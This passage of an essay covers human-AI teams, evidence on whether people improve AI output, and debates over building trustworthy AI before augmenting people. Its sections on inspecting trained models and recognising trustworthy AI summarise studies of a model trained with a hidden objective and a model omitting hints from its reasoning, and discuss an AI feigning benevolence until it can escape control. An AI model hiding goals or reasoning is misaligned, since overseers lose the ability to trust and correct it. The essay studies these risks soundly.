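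In principle, a team never has to do worse than its machine, because the person can accept every answer, though a person who does so contributes nothing. The cyborg period could end without anyone noticing if people kept reviewing the machine's answers out of habit or because the law required it.

### A speed limit on teams

In a chess tournament, both sides get the same amount of time, so a human-machine team doesn't necessarily fall behind a machine when the person spends twenty minutes on a move. Most work doesn't allot equal time in this way, and a slow person delays a fast machine.

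Suppose a person must do a share *h* of a job, measured by how long the job takes without software, and the software does the rest *k* times faster. A job that used to take one hour now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* hours, so the speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a person does 20 per cent of an hour-long job and software does the rest 100 times faster than the person would, the job takes 12 minutes of the person's time and about 29 seconds of the software's, a speed-up of 4.8. Even infinitely fast software would leave the person's 12 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about computers with several processors.

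| Share of the work left to the person | Speed-up if software is 10 times faster | Speed-up if software is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

A hybrid therefore nears the speed of AI only as the person does less. If the software is *k* times faster than a person, the person's share of the work has to fall to 1/(*k* − 1) for the hybrid to reach half the speed of the software alone. When *k* is 100, this share is about 1 per cent, or 36 seconds of a job that would take a person an hour. If the software becomes ten times faster, the share falls to about four seconds.

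People can partly get around this limit by running several jobs at once and working on one while the software works on another. This removes the waiting time, but each job still needs 12 minutes of human work, so the speed-up in the example rises only from 4.8 to 5. A faster link between brain and computer would reduce the time people spend typing and reading, but they would still need as long to think.

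Defenders of hybrids can reply that the formula measures only time and treats every finished job as equally good, whereas human judgment may improve the result. In the example, a person who slows the software from 100 times human speed to 4.8 times would have to make each result about 21 times as valuable to compensate. A gain that large is possible, since one sound bridge design is worth more than a hundred unsound ones. The reply is strongest where one good decision matters more than many quick ones. It holds only if people do improve the machine's decisions, which researchers can test.

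### Experiments on people, machines and teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

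Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed both when people alone did better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They would therefore correct more of its errors and spoil fewer of its correct answers.

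If this pattern is general, the cyborg period in a field should end soon after AI overtakes the people working in it. The victory of ZackS does not fit easily, since two club players added something to engines that would have easily beaten them. The way they worked may explain this. Cramton and Stephen left most of the calculation to the engines and concentrated on openings, plans and disagreements between programs. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, by contrast, the person and the AI both did the whole task, with the person receiving the AI's output and then making the final decision. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either partner alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

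The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this gain was not statistically significant. The comparison is strict, since a manager may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly inflates the standard. The analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together.

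Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. It covered 420 papers, was restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the figures don't establish that teams have fallen further behind. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding is exploratory because those experiments may differ in other ways too.

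The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it provides little evidence about the newest models. Its results still weaken the hope that more capable AI alone would make people and AI better partners.

### Doctors who overrule a better model

A study of skin specialists shows how a human-machine team can be less accurate than the machine alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and cited sources, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one doctor did worse with the model.

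The study's counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They were therefore about three times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. Because the model was right seven times as often as it was wrong, that ratio had to be seven for the doctors to match the model's accuracy.

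Citations made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases if a citation appeared to support the model, and in 2 of 25 cases if none did. Relying on citations was reasonable, since answers with good support were more often correct, but it failed in the cases where the doctors' own judgment was most needed.

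The study doesn't show that hospitals should remove doctors, because it used written questions, whereas doctors in a clinic can examine patients and notice when they leave out part of their history. But it probably overstates how well the team compares with a machine alone, because it used Llama-4 Scout when stronger models were already available. On a larger set of questions from the same collection, GPT-5 scored about 93 per cent. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also found both effects. Its model helped doctors correct errors and consider more diagnoses, but created a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The doctors' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, whereas the model's stayed stable. An expert reviewer may therefore be least reliable on unusual cases,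 where expert review seems necessary.

### Software developers with AI

Software development offers a different test, since developers work on open-ended jobs and can hand parts of them to AI. Early results were discouraging. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

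This is strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, since the developers had defined the tasks before learning whether they could use AI. It is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports, such as a later survey by METR (2026) in which respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

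A follow-up that began in August 2025 produced a more favourable but less reliable result. METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The trial needed people who would do about half their tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Others ran several agents at once, which made it difficult to record how long each task took. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured.

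Workplace records avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers therefore compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and arrived at a more cautious estimate that adoption multiplied output by 1.46.

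The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on about 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company was gaining speed partly by reducing the share of the work that people did, which corresponds to moving down the left-hand column of the table above.

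It is unclear how much harm this did. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that some of the lost review had been catching few faults. But reversals are a crude measure because they miss faults that surface later or make a program harder to maintain.

### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it leads to better software or more of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone until they finish.

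| Stage of production | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink as the work gets closer to its users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links: people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and their slower work limits the overall gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, as in the speed-up formula, even unlimited automation of the early stages brings only a finite gain.

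This limit applies to production as firms organize it now. The formula predicts a jump if AI also takes over the later stages, which agents have already begun to do. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen but total use of apps in their first three months had not. A shortage of buyers' attention would limit machines working alone just as much as hybrids, so this part of the shortfall isn't evidence against including people.

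### Agents with little supervision

None of these software studies tested agents alone on the same jobs, so they can't show directly whether the people improved the result. They do show that people are withdrawing from parts of the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of the pull requests by the end, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer.

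Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform trend. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most pull requests from human-AI teams without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Pull requests written without AI showed the opposite pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

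Agents carried out the 2026 meta-analysis with little human help. They found 15,495 papers, narrowed them to 420, and extracted the results. Vaccaro and her colleagues chose the question, wrote the criteria in advance, checked 30 papers at each main stage, and interpreted the results. They describe their checks as small and warn that the agents could have missed studies or misread designs. Research can go much faster when people do so little of the work, but the researchers then depend on work they have mostly not inspected.

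### Where hybrids still match AI

Whether hybrids match AI alone now depends on the field and on what the person still does. In chess, a team can equal an engine by following its advice, but little evidence suggests that it can do better. The same is becoming true of questions with a fixed set of answers, including some medical ones. Experts still improve accuracy where they have knowledge or information that the model lacks. Once the model is more accurate than they are, they need to be unusually good at telling its rare errors from its correct answers, and the dermatologists did not do this well enough.

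The evidence is less clear for writing, design and other creative work. The 2024 analysis suggested a gain for teams, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm it. In the 2026 update, people and AI performed about equally well alone on such tasks, and such parity favours a cyborg period.

Software development is probably still in its cyborg period, in which people working with agents produce better and more useful software than agents alone. The evidence for this is indirect. Agents write far more code than people can, but developers still choose what to build and do much of the work between code and release. Hybrids are already slower than the agents they use, and they can catch up only by giving those agents more of the remaining work.

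## The argument for building trustworthy AI before augmenting people, from 2001

Vinge hoped in 1993 that amplifying people would be safer than building minds from scratch, but he could not show it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, argued instead for building trustworthy AI first. His plan for doing so, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was published in June 2001 by the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found and which later became MIRI. Yudkowsky (2001) considered whether an uploaded human, or a community of them, would make a safer first superintelligence than an AI, and concluded that even someone with a working uploading device should prefer to let a trustworthy AI go first.

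Being safer than an upload is a high standard for an AI, because an upload would start out with human motives. If an AI could meet that standard, the human part of a hybrid is a weaker safeguard than Vinge had hoped.

### What designers could build into an AI

Yudkowsky's main reason was that people cannot inspect themselves. Nobody can read their own source code, check whether a particular neuron has fired, or replay a train of thought in slow motion. An AI with full access to its code and memory could do all three. Programmers have prejudices they don't notice, and some of these will end up in what they build. Yudkowsky expected an AI that knew this to search its own code for those prejudices and remove them.

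Yudkowsky thought that a person would be more likely than an AI to defend a prejudice, because evolution had given people a talent for rationalizing errors that serve their interests. He saw no reason for an AI to have this talent unless someone put it there. He also thought that groups are often more trustworthy than individuals, because one person's excuses are less likely to fool other people.

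Designers could also give an AI precautions that no brain has. For example, he proposed a counter to track how many improvements the AI had made to itself since a programmer last looked. After 50,000 unwatched improvements the AI would slow its growth and call the programmers, and after 51,000 it would stop and wait for them. He wanted the AI to understand the purpose of the rule and agree with it, because he did not expect restraints to hold a mind that wanted to escape them.

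He proposed checking the result with "wisdom tournaments," in which testers shut down half of the AI's mind, feed it false information, insert bugs, bias its morals and reasoning, and switch off its safeguards. If it still makes the right decisions, in moral tests that would have broken Gandhi, it has a wide margin of safety when everything is working. Engineers similarly test bridges by loading them beyond what they will have to carry. Nobody could run such tests on a living person and then restore the brain to its original state.

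However, an upload is also software. Its keepers could pause it, copy it, replay its thoughts and run it with half its simulated neurons switched off. The copies might be people, which is a strong moral objection to these tests, but the tests could still be informative. The AI's remaining advantage is that someone designed it, so its goals might be written in a form that people can read, and much of the argument depends on whether they are.

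### When to stop waiting

Yudkowsky wrote that in an ideal world, people would not start a superintelligent AI until it was blatantly more trustworthy than any human. He conceded that they might have to settle for less. He would accept this only if the difference in estimated risk between the AI and an upload, or between today's AI and tomorrow's, was small compared with the difference that delay would make to the risk of "planetary Armageddon" from military nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI.

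Suppose an AI started today would turn out disastrously with probability *a*, further work would reduce this to *b*, and some other catastrophe would happen during that work with probability *c*. The total risk of waiting is *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*, so starting now is safer only if

*a* − *b* < *c*(1 − *b*)

If ten years of work would cut the risk from 10 to 4 per cent, waiting is safer as long as the chance of another catastrophe in those ten years is below 6.25 per cent. If that chance is half a per cent a year, waiting gives a total risk of 8.7 per cent, which is slightly safer than starting at once. At one per cent a year, the total is 13.2 per cent, and starting at once is better. Yudkowsky's condition is stricter than the formula, because he wanted the safety given up to be much smaller than the danger avoided.

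The same condition might favour uploading a person if uploading were ready and trustworthy AI were decades away. The condition is also easy to abuse, because *c* includes the risk from rival AI projects. A project that considers its rivals careless has a reason to start early, and its early start gives them the same reason.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky compared risks in this way because he thought people make bad choices when they find every existential risk (one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) equally unacceptable. They may reject a plan with a definite 20 per cent risk of catastrophe in favour of one that has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger but otherwise carries a 90 per cent risk, which makes its overall risk 85.5 per cent.

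He decided which technology should come first by asking how much success with each would help with the others. Trustworthy AI would help with nanotechnology, for example by working on defences while refusing to design weapons. Safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He therefore wanted AI first, regardless of which was more dangerous in itself. In 2001 he applied this test to nanotechnology, mentioning biotechnology and nuclear technology alongside it, but he did not apply it to augmentation.

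Putting one technology before another seems to require delaying the other, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could delay AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. Even if most governments banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until countries outside the ban could build it, then small groups, and finally a lone programmer in a basement. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. A failed ban would also drive out the more careful researchers and leave the work to others.

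His solution was selective support, which means choosing which technology should come first and speeding it up. Which of two technologies arrives first depends on their relative speed, so supporters of one can change the order without stopping the other. They also don't need a majority, because one additional researcher makes a small difference immediately, whereas a ban achieves little until nearly everyone obeys it. The Singularity Institute described its own work as an example of this strategy.

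This resolves the contradiction, but it works well only when the favoured technology is separate from the dangerous one, as solar panels are from coal plants. Much of what helps people build trustworthy AI also helps them build dangerous AI. Sam Altman, who as head of OpenAI was not a neutral judge, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, partly by getting other people interested in it.

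Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of it, so careful projects would not fall far behind. But he argued that faster computers reduce the ingenuity needed to build an AI without reducing the ingenuity needed to make it friendly. With enough computing power, he warned, people could build an AI by directed evolution, a kind of automated trial and error that makes friendliness harder to achieve. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

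### Birds and jumbo jets

Yudkowsky (2008) took up augmentation directly in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He considered someone nervous about AI who would rather scan people into computers and slowly upgrade them to superintelligence. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid growing attached to an option that did not exist.

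He thought it very unlikely that uploading would come first. Simulating every relevant detail of a brain takes far more computing power than the brain has, and scanning a brain neuron by neuron would probably take advanced nanotechnology. Researchers with such scanners would have had detailed pictures of working brain circuits for years. To make the upload smarter, they would also need to understand how those circuits produce intelligence. Anyone with this much computing power and knowledge could already have built an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 to avoid learning the theory of flight.

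He argued that augmenting people is risky because evolution did not build brains for people to modify. Their parts work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can bring on schizophrenia. He argued that the risk of insanity grows as an enhanced person moves further from the ordinary human range. An insane person with superhuman abilities would be a danger to everyone, especially because they might be able to build their own AI.

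Milder enhancement avoids that danger but achieves less. Yudkowsky distinguished raising an average person's IQ to 140 from raising a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. The first produces nothing new, since people with an IQ of 140 already exist, and he suggested that it might be cheaper to find one of them and have them work on the problem. But he underrated the value of having many such people. A drug that gave a million people an IQ of 140 would greatly enlarge the supply of researchers, even if none of them surpassed the best alive.

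He admitted that augmentation has one clear advantage: a kind person starts with all the moral complexity that programmers would have to put into an AI. He also said he was not very confident that trustworthy AI was easier or safer, and that he might change jobs if someone found a better way to augment people. But he refused to stop working on AI safety in the hope that augmented people would solve the problem later, because that plan would end in disaster if augmentation took longer than AI. He expected biology to be slow, regulators to forbid the experiments, and even geniuses to need years of study.

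The 2008 chapter also weakens the 2001 test of which technology helps the other more. Yudkowsky wrote that successful human enhancement would make trustworthy AI easier to build and would help with other technologies too. The test gave a clear order for AI and nanotechnology, because nanotechnology gave AI little help in return. Augmentation and trustworthy AI each help with the other, so the test no longer settles which should come first, and the answer depends mostly on which can arrive in time.

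### Bostrom on the order of technologies

Nick Bostrom examined these questions at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had named the general principle, differential technological development, in 2002. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a set of seminar notes on the book, quotes the principle, which is that people should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that add to existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones. Selective support is the second half of this principle. Bostrom also supported slowing dangerous technologies, although he expected that every important capability within reach would arrive eventually unless scientific and technological work stopped.

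He also distinguished two kinds of risk that Yudkowsky weighs against each other in his proviso. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a condition, such as the risk of an asteroid strike while humanity lacks a defence. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as starting the first superintelligence, and depends mainly on how well people have prepared. Delaying AI increases the state risks but may reduce the step risk.

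Bostrom doubted that brain-computer interfaces would change this picture. A paralysed patient may accept the risks of surgery, but a healthy person has little reason to, since a computer outside the body can provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. The retina already sends nearly ten million bits per second to a part of the brain specialized for interpreting them, so a faster connection would not help people understand information any faster. People also could not simply transmit thoughts to one another, because each brain represents complex ideas in its own way. According to the reading-group guide *SRG 4*, Bostrom's view is that several paths could lead to superintelligence, including enhancement and interfaces, but most of them probably end in machine superintelligence.

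He took drugs, genetic selection and other ways of raising ability more seriously, and gave arguments for and against speeding up their development. More capable people would make faster progress on AI, controlling it, and nearly everything else. If all of these sped up equally, humanity would reach the same dangers with the same preparation, only sooner. It would gain a little by spending fewer years exposed to asteroids. The important question is therefore whether greater ability speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI.

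Bostrom saw a reason to think that augmenting people's intelligence might help research on controlling AI more than research on making it capable. Developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, because they can fix a program that fails at chess and try again. Control of a superintelligence may have to work the first time, so researchers must foresee problems they have never met, and intelligence helps most when they cannot learn from experience. However, augmented researchers would also build AI sooner, and governments and laws may not speed up along with them. There is also more money in making AI capable, so augmented people might mostly work on that.

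Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued in a comment on *We have to Upgrade* that the available augmentation methods would probably achieve little before AI reached a general human level, and that augmented people would then keep up with it for a few weeks or months at most. Any benefit would have to come from better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first human-level systems. This hope is smaller than Vinge's but more realistic, because it doesn't need augmented people to match AI for long.

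### Inspecting a mind that nobody wrote

The claim that people can inspect an AI made most sense for software that someone had written line by line. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. Inspecting its program would not show whether it would beat Kasparov, but might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped that, because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable, people could get strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do that would hold even while it rewrote itself a million times.

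A language model contains no such line of code. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until the answers improve, and nobody decides what any one number means. Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty in 2008, before neural networks became the successful approach to AI. He called them opaque, and his nightmare was that the field would perfect powerful methods that were useless for building trustworthy AI.

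Researchers have made some progress in examining opaque AI models. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a language model. The fourth team, which failed, could only question the model and had no access to its internals or training data. But in another Anthropic study that year, researchers slipped hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the model used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

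People still have far better access to such a model than to a brain. They can record every number in it, repeat the same computation, and change one part to see what happens. But they understand much less of what they find than Yudkowsky had hoped. In this respect, a trained model is closer to an upload than to the AI he had in mind in 2001, because trained models and uploads both come from processes that leave no explanation of how they work. An upload would at least have familiar kinds of motives, and Yudkowsky and colleagues listed emulations of "individual humans with known motivations" as a possible route to safety.

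### Recognizing a trustworthy AI

A trustworthy AI would be of limited use if nobody could tell it was trustworthy. Yudkowsky expected its trustworthiness to be obvious before anyone gave it power. But when he argued against regulation in the same work, he said no court could verify it. A law requiring programmers to write well-organized code would produce code that only looked well organized, and a law requiring friendliness would do no better. That leaves the judgment to researchers who understand the theory, many of whom would be judging their own work.

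Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft of the later chapter that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not fatal if you know that you don't know, but that mistakenly believing you have built one is dangerous. The 2010 paper adds that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop. Wisdom tournaments offer some protection, as a damaged mind may find it harder to keep up a pretence. But an AI's good behaviour while its keepers can switch it off does not show how it would behave once they no longer could.

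If judging an AI takes more ability than anyone has, this argument supports augmenting people first, or at least augmenting the judges. (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since come out in favour of augmentation in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*.) The best reply is that checking is often easier than inventing. A student can follow a proof they could never have found. An AI that came with a proof of its good intentions might therefore convince people less able than itself, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for a trained model.

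Unaugmented people would have similar trouble judging augmented ones. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have warned since 2008 against improving people's abilities faster than their morals. But most of Yudkowsky's objections concern changes to the brain. They hardly apply to a researcher who uses a language model to look for flaws in another AI, since the researcher's brain is unchanged and the researcher can stop using the tool. His case for putting trustworthy AI first is therefore much stronger against uploads and radical enhancement than against the loosely coupled hybrids that already exist.

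### The reversal test

People who want to delay augmentation may be judging the evidence fairly, or they may prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to tell the difference in a 2006 paper, *The Reversal Test*. They would ask anyone who thinks raising a quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is about the best one. If they can't, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

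Someone might oppose raising researchers' ability before trustworthy AI exists because abler researchers would build dangerous AI sooner. The same reasoning implies that making researchers slightly less able would be good, which few people would accept. An opponent could answer that less able researchers would also be worse at safety work. But then abler researchers would be better at it, which leaves Bostrom's question of whether safety work or AI development would gain more.

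The test does not rule out every objection. Bostrom and Ord accepted that a change can be risky or have other drawbacks in itself, even when the new level would be better than the old. Yudkowsky's fear that people with altered brains would go mad is an objection of this kind, and it gives no reason to want people to be less intelligent than they are now.

Bostrom and Ord devised a second version for such cases. In it, a poison in a city's water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so the authorities offset the loss with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. When the poison later disappears, the citizens are smarter than they were before the poisoning. If it would be foolish to undo that gain, the present level of intelligence has no special merit, and the case against raising it must rest on the dangers of the transition.

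People have already tried a rough version of this experiment with software. AI safety researchers have search engines and language models that their predecessors in 2001 lacked, and the same tools have helped the people who build AI. Someone who thinks augmentation should wait could consistently want to take these tools away from both groups. Otherwise, they need a reason to reject the next tool that doesn't also apply to the existing ones, and the risks of surgery may well be one.

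## Whether people stay safe when their abilities grow, from 2008

Yudkowsky's main objection to augmenting people was that altered brains might go mad. But someone could stay sane through augmentation and still become dangerous. The hope that hybrids will be safe rests on their starting with human values, and it could fail in three ways. The person's values might stay the same but do far more harm once the person has more power. The augmentation might change the person's values. Or a few augmented people might gain so much power that nobody else can hold them to account.

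### Ordinary motives with greater power

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for the first danger in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. In later work, Persson writes that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology. People care most about those near them and about the near future. This bias did limited damage when a person could kill at most a few neighbours. In the mid-twentieth century, a handful of states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to acquire similar power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology or AI.

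Drugs or genetic changes that made people cleverer would speed up the science behind such weapons. Fenton (2010) summarizes the argument in *The perils of failing to enhance*, writing that a "morally corrupt minority" would share in the results. Persson and Savulescu concluded that cognitive enhancement should not go ahead without moral enhancement, which strengthens motives such as altruism and a sense of justice. They were writing about biological enhancement, but their argument depends on what people become able to do, so it applies equally to augmentation by software.

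The number of people able to cause a catastrophe greatly affects the total risk. Suppose 1,000 people could each wipe out humanity, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If augmentation gives a million people the same power, and each has the same chance of using it, the risk rises to 63 per cent a year without anyone's character getting worse.

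By the same calculation, a voluntary moral treatment that made 99 per cent of those million people harmless would still leave 10,000 dangerous people and a risk of 1 per cent a year. The people who refused it might also be more dangerous than average. The treatment would therefore have to reach almost everyone, and Persson and Savulescu were willing to make it compulsory.

People who aren't corrupt can also do great harm. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold write that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly", because they find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. In 1921 the American engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. He took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In 1924, after workers making the additive had died, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that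 it was safe. Leaded petrol polluted the air of cities around the world, and was still sold somewhere until 2021. Many people play down a danger to others when their work depends on it, but few have the ability to cause harm on that scale.

### Harris on freedom and reasoning

The British philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement threatens the "freedom to fall". He argued that if a treatment made people unable to do wrong, there would be no virtue in their doing right. Persson and Savulescu answered that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as people who are already good. People don't usually consider someone unfree because they can't bring themselves to rob a neighbour.

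That answer works less well when somebody else controls the treatment. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that intervenes only when a person chooses to act immorally. Robert Sparrow replied in *Better living through chemistry* that even this machine could make people unfree. He used the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not they use it. Sparrow also thought that any technology for shaping people's dispositions was much more likely to be used for ill than for good. A built-in safeguard against bad behaviour by augmented people would face both objections.

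Harris also thought that much of moral enhancement would come from better reasoning. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, and someone who reasons well is more likely to give them up. But people often know what is right and fail to do it, and a cleverer person may also be better at finding excuses.

Harris's more practical objection was that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend this objection to moral enhancement, which also depends on scientific progress. Persson and Savulescu concede that drugs, surgery or genetic changes that make people more altruistic would require much more research. If cognitively enhanced scientists are needed for that research, a rule that moral enhancement must come first could prevent both kinds of enhancement.

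### Human values in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, approached the problem from the perspective of AI safety in two posts in December 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when their inputs differ from the data they were trained on. A program trained to recognize cows in fields may miss a cow on a beach. Such systems can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. A change to a photograph too slight for people to notice can make a program label a panda as a gibbon. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

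He worried that even an AI that faithfully served its users could expose these faults. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. It might also persuade them of false moral arguments, though that risk concerns the software's influence. His other post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, advised researchers not to start by assuming that humans are safe. He suggested that AI could help people reflect on their morals, or that people could transfer power to AIs designed from the start to be safe. The second idea resembles Yudkowsky's preference for letting a trustworthy AI go first.

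"One person, one vote" shows how a value can fail in this way. It is a good rule as long as people can't copy themselves. If an upload could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election, giving each copy a vote would hand power to whoever could afford the most computers, but denying them votes might disenfranchise a thousand people. Someone fully committed to democracy could still not know which to choose.

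The analogy has limits. Programmers can check whether a photograph shows a cow, but values have no agreed list of correct answers. When a newly powerful person abandons an old commitment, one observer may see corruption and another moral growth. People can also protect themselves from error in ways that simple classifiers cannot, by noticing that they are confused, waiting, asking others and changing their minds. They kept their capacity for sympathy when they moved from small bands to cities of strangers, although the move took thousands of years and included many atrocities.

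In a later post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values*, Wei Dai asked whether people who start with somewhat different values would tend to converge as they reflected on them. If so, modest errors at the start would matter less. Nobody knows whether they would converge, and even if they would, a person whose power doubles every few months may act before they have finished reflecting.

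### Drugs and electrodes that change motives

Doctors have more direct evidence that changing a brain can change what a person wants. Parkinson's disease reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and some patients take drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate it. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported interviews with 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada. Among those taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had an impulse control disorder (compulsive gambling, sexual behaviour, buying or binge eating), compared with 6.9 per cent of the others.

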